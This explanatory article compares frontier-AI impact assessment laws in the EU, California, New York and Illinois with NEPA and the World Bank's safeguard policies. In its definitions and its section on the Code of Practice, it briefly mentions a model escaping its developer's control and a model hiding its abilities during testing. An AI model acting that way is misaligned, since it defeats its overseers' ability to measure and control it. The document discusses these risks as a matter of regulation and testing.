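# Mandatory impact assessments for frontier AI deployment

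## What a required impact assessment is and which AI models it covers

An impact assessment is a written forecast of the harms that a project or system may cause, with measures to reduce them. It is prepared before the project is approved or the system is released to the public. Governments have required these assessments for dams, roads and mines since 1970. More recently, a few have begun requiring them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, of the kind that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer must examine whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or could itself carry out a cyberattack without human direction, and must report the findings to the public or to a regulator.

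As of October 2026, the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois impose duties of this kind or soon will. All four laws apply to a small group of companies that sell the same product worldwide, so each government has to reckon with lighter rules elsewhere. Government-owned development banks, which lend for projects in poorer countries, faced this problem earlier. The World Bank made environmental assessment a condition of its project loans in 1989, and lenders with fewer conditions later competed for the same borrowers. Its experience is some of the best evidence on whether assessment rules stay strong when those they bind can go elsewhere.

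### From environmental statements to AI

The modern impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in December 1969 and President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Under the Act, a federal agency must prepare a "detailed statement" before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the action's expected effects, its unavoidable harms, and the alternatives to it. Issuing a permit counts as a federal action, so the requirement also covers private projects that need federal permission, such as a ski resort or railway. The agency is responsible for the statement even when a private company proposes the project.

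Few federal actions receive a full impact statement. Agencies exempt whole categories of routine work, write a short assessment where the effects are uncertain, and reserve the full statement for large cases. Any assessment regime needs a similar sorting step, since a full forecast takes months of work. The AI laws sort models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

Canada applied impact assessments to government software in 2019, when the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Federal departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put into production a system that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. They must also publish the result. The questions cover the system's design, its data, the kind of decision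 and the people affected. Each answer carries points, and the total places the system at one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects at Level I to irreversible ones at Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions has its raw score reduced by 15%. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. At Levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision.

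The EU's version, Article 27 of the AI Act, requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. It applies to uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or deciding on welfare benefits. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to rate people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom the use will affect, what harm could follow and what it will do if the harm occurs. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others on high-risk systems, to December 2027.

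Under both Canada's questionnaire and Article 27, the organisation that uses a system assesses that use. A benefits office can identify the applicants its software will rank, and it knows what happens to someone ranked wrongly. The developer of a general-purpose model can't identify everyone affected, because customers will use the model for tasks as different as writing code and answering medical questions, and some will find uses the developer never thought of. But the developer can examine what the model is able to do and how easily someone could use that ability to cause harm. A benefits office has neither the staff nor the access to test whether the model underneath its software could help design a pathogen. Neither assessment can therefore replace the other, and the laws on frontier AI concern the assessment of the model.

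In Article 27, "deploying" a system means using it in one's own work, whereas in the US state laws a developer deploys a model by making it available to outside users.

### A duty to assess and a duty to stay below a limit

A law can require someone to assess how much harm a project will do, or it can limit that harm, as an emissions standard for power plants does. NEPA requires an assessment but sets no limit on harm, as two Supreme Court cases show.

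*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a planned ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an environmental statement and granted a permit. Opponents objected that the statement had no finished plan for protecting the local mule deer and the valley's air, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". It held that a statement must discuss ways of reducing harm in reasonable detail, but that the agency need not have a complete plan or carry one out. The Court added that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected the entire deer herd to disappear.

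*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned how much an agency has to investigate. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The majority told courts to defer substantially to an agency's judgment about the scope and depth of its statement. It also held that the board did not have to assess the effects of separate projects, such as oil wells that other people might drill because of the railway. A NEPA statement is still compulsory after this ruling, but it is much harder to challenge one for leaving something out.

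The same problem of scope arises for AI models, whose effects come mostly from what other people build and do with them. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, settles part of this problem with a definition that excludes harm a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model "materially contributed" to it.

The state laws go slightly further than NEPA in limiting risk. The states set no ceiling on risk themselves, but a large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. The developer chooses the danger thresholds in the framework and may change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of that state's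 law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and violations include a developer's breach of its own framework. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped that ban.

The EU Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, whereas NEPA imposes no duty to act on an assessment's findings. However, the EU Act does not quantify how much risk may remain.

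### What the four laws cover

FLOP, in the table, means floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic. Lawmakers count the total that a developer spends on training a model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
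| **Revenue test** | None | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the duties on catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Effective date** | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Trigger** | Reaching the threshold, or learning that the model will reach it | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same as California, for models with a link to New York | Same as California |
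| **Harms** | Systemic risk: large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California | Same as California |

The three state columns are nearly identical because New York and Illinois worked from California's text. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois's law was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main new requirement is a yearly audit by an outside firm.

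The 10^26 compute threshold predates the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces the states' use of a high compute threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It also finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

The state laws and the EU differ more on harms than the table suggests. The state laws treat fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage as a catastrophic risk only if the harm comes from a single incident and the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaped the control of its developer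 or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. It would probably also exclude a model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal a few thousand dollars each, since no single incident would reach the threshold. The EU's definition sets no minimum number of deaths. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of a significant impact on the EU market. CSIS lists large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the harms that the EU adds.

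The EU duty can begin during training, while the state duties apply mainly at release. The European Commission's *Article 52*, part of its consolidated text of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test or the developer learns that it will. The state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report on the model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so publishing on launch day is enough. NEPA is stricter because the statement must exist before the agency decides. Deployment does not include lending the model to an outside laboratory for testing or using it inside the company. For internal use, the developer separately sends a state office a confidential summary under the state laws of any catastrophic risk assessment it has made, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

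New York and Illinois also have a requirement that doesn't depend on a model's release. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but doesn't cover the model's risks. New York's law covers any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, but exempts accredited universities there when they do academic research.

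The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate starting date for the transparency report, so the duty presumably begins with the Act in January 2027. The report must summarise risk assessments that the developer made under its frontier AI framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until January 2028. This gap will matter little to a company that already keeps a framework for California.

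### A worked example

A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual rule for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the model takes about four more operations.

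Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than five times the EU threshold and a little over half the states' threshold. The developer must therefore notify the Commission and assess systemic risk, but California's law imposes no duties on it, whatever its revenue, unless it has also trained a model above the state threshold.

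The answer could change after the main training run, because state law also counts compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, now uses a lot of compute at leading companies. If this developer used another 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP on it, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply.

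Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on the same 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. In the states, the developer's duties then depend on its revenue. If the company and its affiliates took in $2 billion last year, it counts as a large frontier developer and must produce the framework, the summaries of its risk assessments and the quarterly summaries on internal use. With revenue of $100 million, it would have to produce a much less detailed transparency report, listing a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It would also have to report serious safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no state would require it to assess that risk.

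Such a company could easily exist. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, both plausible figures for recent hardware. The run then takes about 125 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million, which a company can raise from investors long before it earns that much from customers. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's figures, so a fast-growing company can release a frontier model some months before the fuller duties apply to it. A small laboratory with a rich parent can still meet the threshold, because the test counts affiliates' revenue.

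### Capable models below the threshold

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability largely because it is convenient. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and lists criteria for a good one. Developers should be able to tell early, if possible before training, whether the law will cover them, and the test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders. Training compute does well on all of these criteria, while a direct test of dangerous capabilities does badly because nobody can run it until the model exists and its result depends on how hard the testers try.

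Compute thresholds cover less over time because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A new model with that capability would then fall outside the state laws, and soon afterwards it would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

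A model's design also affects its estimated training compute. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to the leading American models of the time, which makes it a clear public example of a strong model that falls below both compute thresholds.

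Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, though its own training run may use little compute. A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute on each question, which training thresholds don't count.

EU law deals with these cases mainly through designation. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model creates only a presumption that it has "high-impact capabilities". The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, a passage of the Act's preamble, describes such designations as a complement to the threshold. It also counts computation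 used to generate synthetic training data towards the total, which should bring in some distilled models. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, test results and the number of users.

A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may contest the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the classification stands.

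Designation can come too late in a regime that depends on assessing models before release. The Commission first has to learn of the model, and if the developer never came near the threshold, the Commission may well learn of it from the launch. The assessment then comes after the public has the model, and if the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, whatever the assessment shows.

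New York's bill of June 2025 tried to cover distilled models. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if a developer distilled it from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. The final text kept only the compute threshold, so a cheap distilled model is now outside the law in all three states.

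The European Commission must amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make them out of date. Parliament and the member states can object, but they do not have to pass a new law. The process is slower in California, New York and Illinois, where only the legislature can change the threshold, though state agencies will recommend any amendments they think are needed. California's Department of Technology will send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, New York's new AI office will report from 2028, and the Illinois agency will report from 2029. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

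## How the World Bank's layered safeguards work

The World Bank can't pass laws, but governments that borrow from it must accept its conditions. Until the 1980s those conditions were light. According to Dann and Riegner's *The World Bank's Environmental and Social Safeguards*, a loan agreement essentially obliged the Bank to pay out the money and the borrower to repay it, and the borrower built projects such as roads and dams under its own laws. The Bank then added environmental and social rules one at a time, often after a project had gone badly. In 1998 it grouped ten of them as its "safeguard policies", according to *Protecting Your Rights*, a guide by Bank Information Center, a group that monitors the Bank.

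Together the policies formed a series of checks, from the initial screening of proposals to a body that heard complaints. Later checks could catch what earlier ones had missed. The policies applied to new projects until 2018, when a framework the Bank had adopted in 2016 took effect.

### The dam on the Narmada

In 1985 the Bank approved $450 million in loans for Sardar Sarovar, a dam on the Narmada River in western India with a large canal network (Human Rights Watch, 1992). The project was meant to bring irrigation, electricity and drinking water to the region, but it would also force many people off their land. The World Bank Inspection Panel's history of its first 25 years puts the number at more than 120,000, and Dann and Riegner put it at more than 140,000. River Resource Hub's *New Independent Review Documents Failure of Narmada River Dam*, a campaigners' account, puts it at over 300,000.

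Villagers organised against the dam, and groups in Europe and the United States took up their cause. In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, asked Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review. Morse reported in June 1992. He recommended that construction stop while the Bank carried out the missing studies, according to the World Bank staff memo *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992).

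In October Morse and his deputy, Thomas Berger, wrote to the Bank's new president that a Bank paper had misrepresented their findings to the executive directors. Their letter for the Independent Review (1992) repeated that Sardar Sarovar had never had a proper environmental impact assessment. India still had no environmental work plan, which the Bank had legally required by the end of 1985. The Bank's paper also mentioned "only" 24,000 families losing a substantial part of their land to the canals, but Morse and Berger pointed out that this meant at least 120,000 people.

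The Bank had some environmental and resettlement requirements, but its staff had not enforced them. A second review in 1992, by Bank vice-president Willi Wapenhans, found an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for getting as many projects approved as possible. Stricter rules for borrowers would not have solved this problem, because the staff who applied the rules had a reason to overlook them.

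The Bank at first decided to keep lending and to review India's progress on resettlement in April 1993, according to Down To Earth's *World Bank to continue aid*. On 30 March 1993, before that review, India announced that it would forgo the rest of the loan. Accounts differ on who ended the loan. *Muddy waters* (Wade, 2011) describes it as the first that the Bank had cancelled on environmental or resettlement grounds. Some observers thought that the Bank had pressed India to withdraw to save the Bank's reputation, according to Probe International's *Was India forced to reject World Bank aid?* (1993).

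According to the same article, India turned down 500 crore rupees (5 billion), about 4% of the project's cost of 13,000 crore. A lender that supplies so small a share can't easily stop a project. McGirk's *Reprieve for sacred river* reported that the project's director said work would continue, though the Bank's exit also made Japan and Germany hesitate to help. India eventually finished the dam.

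### Pressure from Washington

Campaigners had the most success through the US Congress. The United States is the Bank's largest shareholder, and Congress must approve US contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

The best-known result is the Pelosi amendment, named after its sponsor, Representative Nancy Pelosi. According to the U.S. Code's *Assessment of environmental impact of proposed multilateral development bank actions*, Congress enacted it on 19 December 1989. It requires the Treasury to instruct the US director at each development bank not to vote for a proposal with significant environmental effects unless an assessment has been available for at least 120 days. Dann and Riegner date the amendment to the early 1990s and write that it made US contributions to IDA depend on environmental assessment, but the statute's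 text supports neither claim. The restriction took effect two years after enactment, which may explain the later date in some accounts.

The World Bank issued its first directive on environmental assessment on 31 October 1989, seven weeks before the amendment became law, according to the Bank's *Review Process*. The new law can't have caused that directive, although Congress had pressed the Bank on its environmental record since hearings in 1983.

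The amendment affected how the banks applied their rules. According to *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies* (Sanford and Fletcher, 1998), US directors opposed more than 100 development bank loans on these grounds between 1992 and 1996, mostly in the first two years. The banks' boards approved nearly all of the loans anyway, but the banks changed their procedures, and the United States soon had little reason to object to late assessments. American officials exerted much of their influence by negotiating with bank staff before a vote.

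Congress used its control of funding more directly in 1993. A House subcommittee led by Representative Barney Frank heard testimony from people harmed by Bank projects and threatened to block the next US contribution to IDA unless the Bank created an accountability body. The Bank's board set up the Inspection Panel that September.

### Screening and assessment

The Panel's first case concerned Arun III, a proposed dam in eastern Nepal, and its history shows how each layer worked and where it failed. The dam would have been the largest in the country and cost about $800 million, and the project included an access road into a valley that had none. It predated Operational Policy 4.01, the Bank's main rule on environmental assessment from 1999, but the directives then in force required many of the same steps.

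Bank staff first sorted every proposal by its likely harm. Under Operational Policy 4.01, set out in the World Bank's *Environmental Assessment* (1999), Category A covered projects likely to have significant harmful effects that were sensitive (irreversible, for example), diverse or unprecedented. Category B projects had effects that were confined to particular sites and that the borrower could usually reduce by known methods. Category C projects had little or no effect and needed no further assessment. A further category covered money the Bank lent through local financial institutions. The Bank screened more than a thousand projects between 1989 and 1996, and placed about 10% in A, 41% in B and 49% in C.

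A project's category determined how much work followed, so the project manager had a reason to choose a low one. The Bank acknowledged in its guidance a tendency to put borderline projects in Category B and hope that nothing more serious emerged. Moving a project to Category A later meant extra studies, consultation and delay. Sanford and Fletcher found that American officials who asked for such a move usually failed to get it. The Inspection Panel later found that in 1999 the Bank had put a plan to resettle farmers in western China in too low a category, and China eventually gave up the loan. Arun III was harder to misclassify because the Bank's guidance listed dams among its examples of Category A.

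For a Category A project, the borrower had to produce the assessment using independent experts, so the firm that designed a dam could not also assess it. For the riskiest projects, the borrower normally added an advisory panel of internationally recognised specialists. The experts compared the project with feasible alternatives, including building nothing, and recommended ways to prevent or reduce harm. The Bank could demand more work. It could not begin its appraisal, the full examination of a project before a loan, until it had received the report and the borrower had made it public.

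Under this arrangement the borrower hired and paid the experts while it was waiting for a loan. Most assessments in the 1990s cost between $60,000 and $200,000 and took more than a year, and engineers kept designing the projects in the meantime. In a 1996 evaluation by the Bank, 76% of its staff and 81% of borrowers complained that the results arrived too late to use.

The Panel found that the assessment for Arun III had taken "a piecemeal approach". The Bank had also appraised the project and negotiated its terms before the assessment was complete. The rule on timing existed to prevent this, but the staff who had to apply it themselves wanted to move ahead.

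### Policies for particular harms

A general report can predict that a reservoir will flood several villages without settling what the government owes the villagers. The Bank addressed such questions in separate policies, which the World Bank's *Environmental and Social Policies* lists by subject, including involuntary resettlement, indigenous peoples, forests, natural habitats, pest management, dam safety and international waterways. A borrower whose project involved one of these subjects had further duties, often including a separate plan. For example, it had to restore the livelihoods of people it displaced, and a large dam needed its own panel of safety experts.

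Some of these policies limited the harm a project could do. For example, the Bank would not finance a project that significantly converted or degraded critical natural habitats, however thorough the assessment. NEPA, the model for the Bank's assessment policy, has no such limit.

Specific rules also make disputes easier to settle. On the Narmada, the state of Madhya Pradesh proposed to give one hectare to each landless family it moved. Morse and Berger could reply that an Indian tribunal had set a minimum of two hectares in 1979. Without such a figure, the two sides would have had to argue over whether one hectare was "adequate".

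The policy on indigenous peoples was hard to apply at Arun III because indigenous families lived scattered through the valley, in much the same conditions as their neighbours. The Bank's management proposed extending the policy's protections to everyone there. The Panel accepted this, provided that the Bank kept supervising and monitoring the result.

Separate policies protect people only from the harms that someone has thought to list. The safeguards had no policy on labour conditions, for instance, until the Bank replaced them. They also applied only to investment projects. A loan to support new forestry or mining laws came under a weaker policy, although such laws can affect far more land than one dam.

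### From the management plan to the loan agreement

For a Category A project, the borrower also had to write an environmental management plan. The World Bank's *Environmental Management Plan* (1999) defines this as a plan that sets out the measures to reduce harm, the monitoring, and the institutions that will carry them out. In the 1990s the Bank's regional environment staff had to clear a project before loan negotiations could begin, so they could delay a project with a weak plan.

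The Bank and the borrower then wrote the main commitments into the loan agreement, which made them legal obligations. The Forest Service in *Robertson* had no legal duty to carry out the measures in its statement.

A plan could still require more than the borrower could deliver. The Panel found that Arun III's Regional Action Program lacked suitable means of protecting the valley's remaining cloud forests. Nepal had little experience with such projects and would have needed a very large programme to train staff and build up its agencies, but nobody had yet identified funding for it.

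### Consultation, disclosure and the vote

The borrower had to consult affected people and local organisations at least twice on a Category A project. The first consultation came before the experts' instructions were final, while local people could still influence what the assessment would examine. The second came after the draft report, which the borrower had to put in a place accessible to them, along with summaries in a form and language they could understand. If a government refused to let the Bank release the report, staff stopped work on the project if it was funded by an IDA loan and referred the matter to the board if it was funded by an ordinary loan.

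Consultation depends on people being free to object. In the western China case, the Panel described a climate of fear in which residents were reluctant to speak openly. Disclosure also often came late, after staff and the borrower had settled the project's main design. Complaints about Arun III included objections to how information was disclosed and how alternatives were studied.

The board of executive directors, which represents the member governments, then approved or refused the loan. Its members vote in proportion to their countries' shares, and they normally approved loans. The board contributed mainly by setting a deadline for the other documents, and the American 120-day rule made that deadline more important. The board never voted on the main loan for Arun III.

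### Supervision and unpaid money

The Bank pays project loans in stages and can suspend payments if the borrower breaks the agreement. During construction, the borrower reported on its compliance, the progress of its mitigation measures and the results of monitoring, and Bank staff checked its performance against the assessment and the agreement. This arrangement gives the Bank leverage over the builder that an assessment ending at approval does not provide.

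The Bank's leverage shrinks with each payment, while the harm to displaced people often comes late, when the reservoir fills. When India gave up further payments on the Narmada loan, the Bank's general counsel cited the general conditions that applied to every loan and insisted that India's duties under the agreement remained in force (Shihata, 1993, *Office Memorandum from Ibrahim Shihata (Sardar Sarovar)*). But by then the Bank had no more payments on that loan to withhold.

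The Bank also supervised its projects too little. A 1996 Bank review concluded that supervision of Category A projects was generally insufficient even to determine their environmental performance. The Panel found that the Bank had not properly supervised resettlement under Nepal's existing credit agreement connected with Arun III, and so had failed to enforce the agreement's terms.

### Complaints to the Inspection Panel

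The board created the Inspection Panel on 22 September 1993. It has three members and hears complaints from two or more people in the borrowing country who believe that a Bank project has harmed or will harm them because the Bank broke its own policies. A letter is enough to file a complaint, and complainants can keep their names confidential.

The Panel checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends whether to investigate, but the board decides. After an investigation, the Panel reports its findings to the board, the Bank's management proposes a response, and the board decides what to do. The Panel can't investigate the borrowing government, order compensation or stop a project. It is useful to the board because it is independent of the staff who prepare loans, and the board would otherwise hear mainly from those staff.

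A local organisation complained about Arun III in October 1994 on behalf of four residents. Management insisted it had followed every relevant policy, but the board approved an investigation, which produced the findings described above. The Panel also questioned the economic case for the dam. The Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, ordered a separate review, which concluded that the project was not economically viable. He withdrew the Bank's support in August 1995. This account comes from the Panel's own history, which naturally emphasises the Panel's influence, but even that history doesn't show that the environmental failures alone would have stopped the dam.

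A complaint over a bridge across the Jamuna River in Bangladesh shows more clearly what this layer adds. Engineers did the feasibility study in the rainy season, when the river covers its low islands, and overlooked about 70,000 people who farmed there in the dry months. The resettlement plan therefore left these farmers out, so better supervision of the plan would not have helped them. Their case reached the Panel in 1996, and management and the government drew up a compensation policy while preparing their reply. In 1998 the Panel reported that the policy was working, with minor difficulties.

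The board often blocked the Panel in its early years. Only two of the first 15 complaints led to investigations, and the board rejected the Panel's recommendation to investigate in four cases. Management learned to submit a plan of remedies before the board voted, which gave directors a reason to skip the investigation. Borrowing governments also resisted scrutiny. In 1999 the board narrowed the first stage to an eligibility check, and over the next decade it approved all 20 investigations the Panel recommended.

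### The layers beside the rules on frontier AI

Some of these layers have close counterparts in the AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois. For example, the frontier AI framework in the state laws resembles a management plan because it binds the developer that wrote it. But the developer can rewrite its framework on its own, whereas a borrower needs the Bank's agreement to change a loan contract.

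Frontier developers also don't borrow from governments, so regulators have no loan funds to withhold and rely largely on fines. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the fuller requirements.

Outsiders have a much smaller role under the AI laws. California lets members of the public report serious safety incidents to a state office, and the EU lets companies that build on a model complain to its AI Office. Neither arrangement gives anyone harmed by a model the right to an independent investigation of whether the developer or the regulator followed the rules.

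| World Bank layer | Who acted, and what they could refuse | Nearest counterpart in the four AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening** | Bank staff chose a category and could require a full assessment | Compute thresholds; revenue tests in the states; designation by the European Commission |
| **Assessment** | Borrower's independent experts wrote a report; the Bank could demand more work | Developer's own risk assessment |
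| **Policies for particular harms** | Borrower wrote separate plans; the Bank could refuse projects that broke a policy's limits | **None.** The laws name particular dangers but have no separate policy for each |
| **Management plan** | Borrower accepted duties in the loan agreement; the Bank could refuse to negotiate | Frontier AI framework in the states; duty to mitigate systemic risk in the EU |
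| **Disclosure** | Borrower published the assessment before appraisal; the Bank could stop processing the loan | Transparency report in the states, due by launch day |
| **Consultation** | Borrower met affected people at least twice; the Bank could require more consultation | **None** |
| **Approval** | Board voted on the loan and could refuse it | **None.** No authority has to approve a release in advance |
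| **Supervision** | Borrower reported and Bank staff checked; the Bank could suspend payments | Incident reports; summaries on internal use in the states; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028; fines |
| **Complaints** | Affected people applied to the Inspection Panel; the board could refuse an investigation | **None** for people harmed by a model |

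## What a frontier developer must assess and report

A frontier AI developer assesses its own model, whereas a World Bank borrower had to use independent experts. In the EU, the developer must explain to a regulator why it considers the model's risks acceptable. In California, New York and Illinois, it must publish a summary of the assessment it made under its own framework.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

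Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, deal with and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, the duty to assess covers risks from developing the model, putting it on the market and using it.

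The Article doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how it should decide that a risk is low enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the tests in some detail but only partly explains how to make that decision. Its safety and security chapter is 40 pages long. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and they wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

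A company can sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or it can satisfy the Commission in some other way. *Article 55* grants a presumption of conformity to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. This presumption means regulators will assume that a company complies. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories of the Code gain the presumption, but that probably overstates their protection. Samwald and colleagues write that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

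### The framework

A signatory first writes a framework, which is the EU's counterpart to the frontier AI framework in the state laws. For each main risk, the developer defines tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the company's models will reach the next tier. It also identifies trigger points during development, such as an amount of training compute, at which staff will run quick tests. If a government or anyone else outside the company influences release decisions, the framework must explain how.

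The developer must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Because the developer has two weeks to give that notice, the framework may be due six weeks after the developer first expects to cross the compute threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full text within five business days.

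The developer then reviews the framework at least once a year. It checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and records any breaches and the reasons for them. Under the Code, the developer must send the AI Office every update to the framework but does not have to send the review, so the office may have to ask before it learns of a breach.

### Finding and analysing the risks

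Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. A developer could therefore set aside the risk of fake sexual images of real people, for instance, because much older models can make them too.

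For each risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and then tests the model. It uses this material to work out the steps that lead to harm and to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

The rules on testing are the most demanding part of the Code. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, because a model often performs much better with good instructions and the right software tools. Testers must therefore be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario. Where appropriate, they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since an attacker may get around them. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during a test. The Code normally requires outside evaluators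 as well as the company's own team.

Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days, which they consider enough for most tests. Unlike a World Bank assessment, an AI test doesn't require a season of fieldwork, but four weeks is a short time to design a new test, run it, find its faults and run it again.

The final estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Two developers could run equally careful tests and use the same word for quite different levels of danger, so the word means little without the reasoning behind it.

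### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer next compares its findings with the tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

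Signatories have committed not to go ahead if they find an unacceptable risk, although each signatory decides which risks are unacceptable. NEPA never requires an agency to stop because it has found such a risk.

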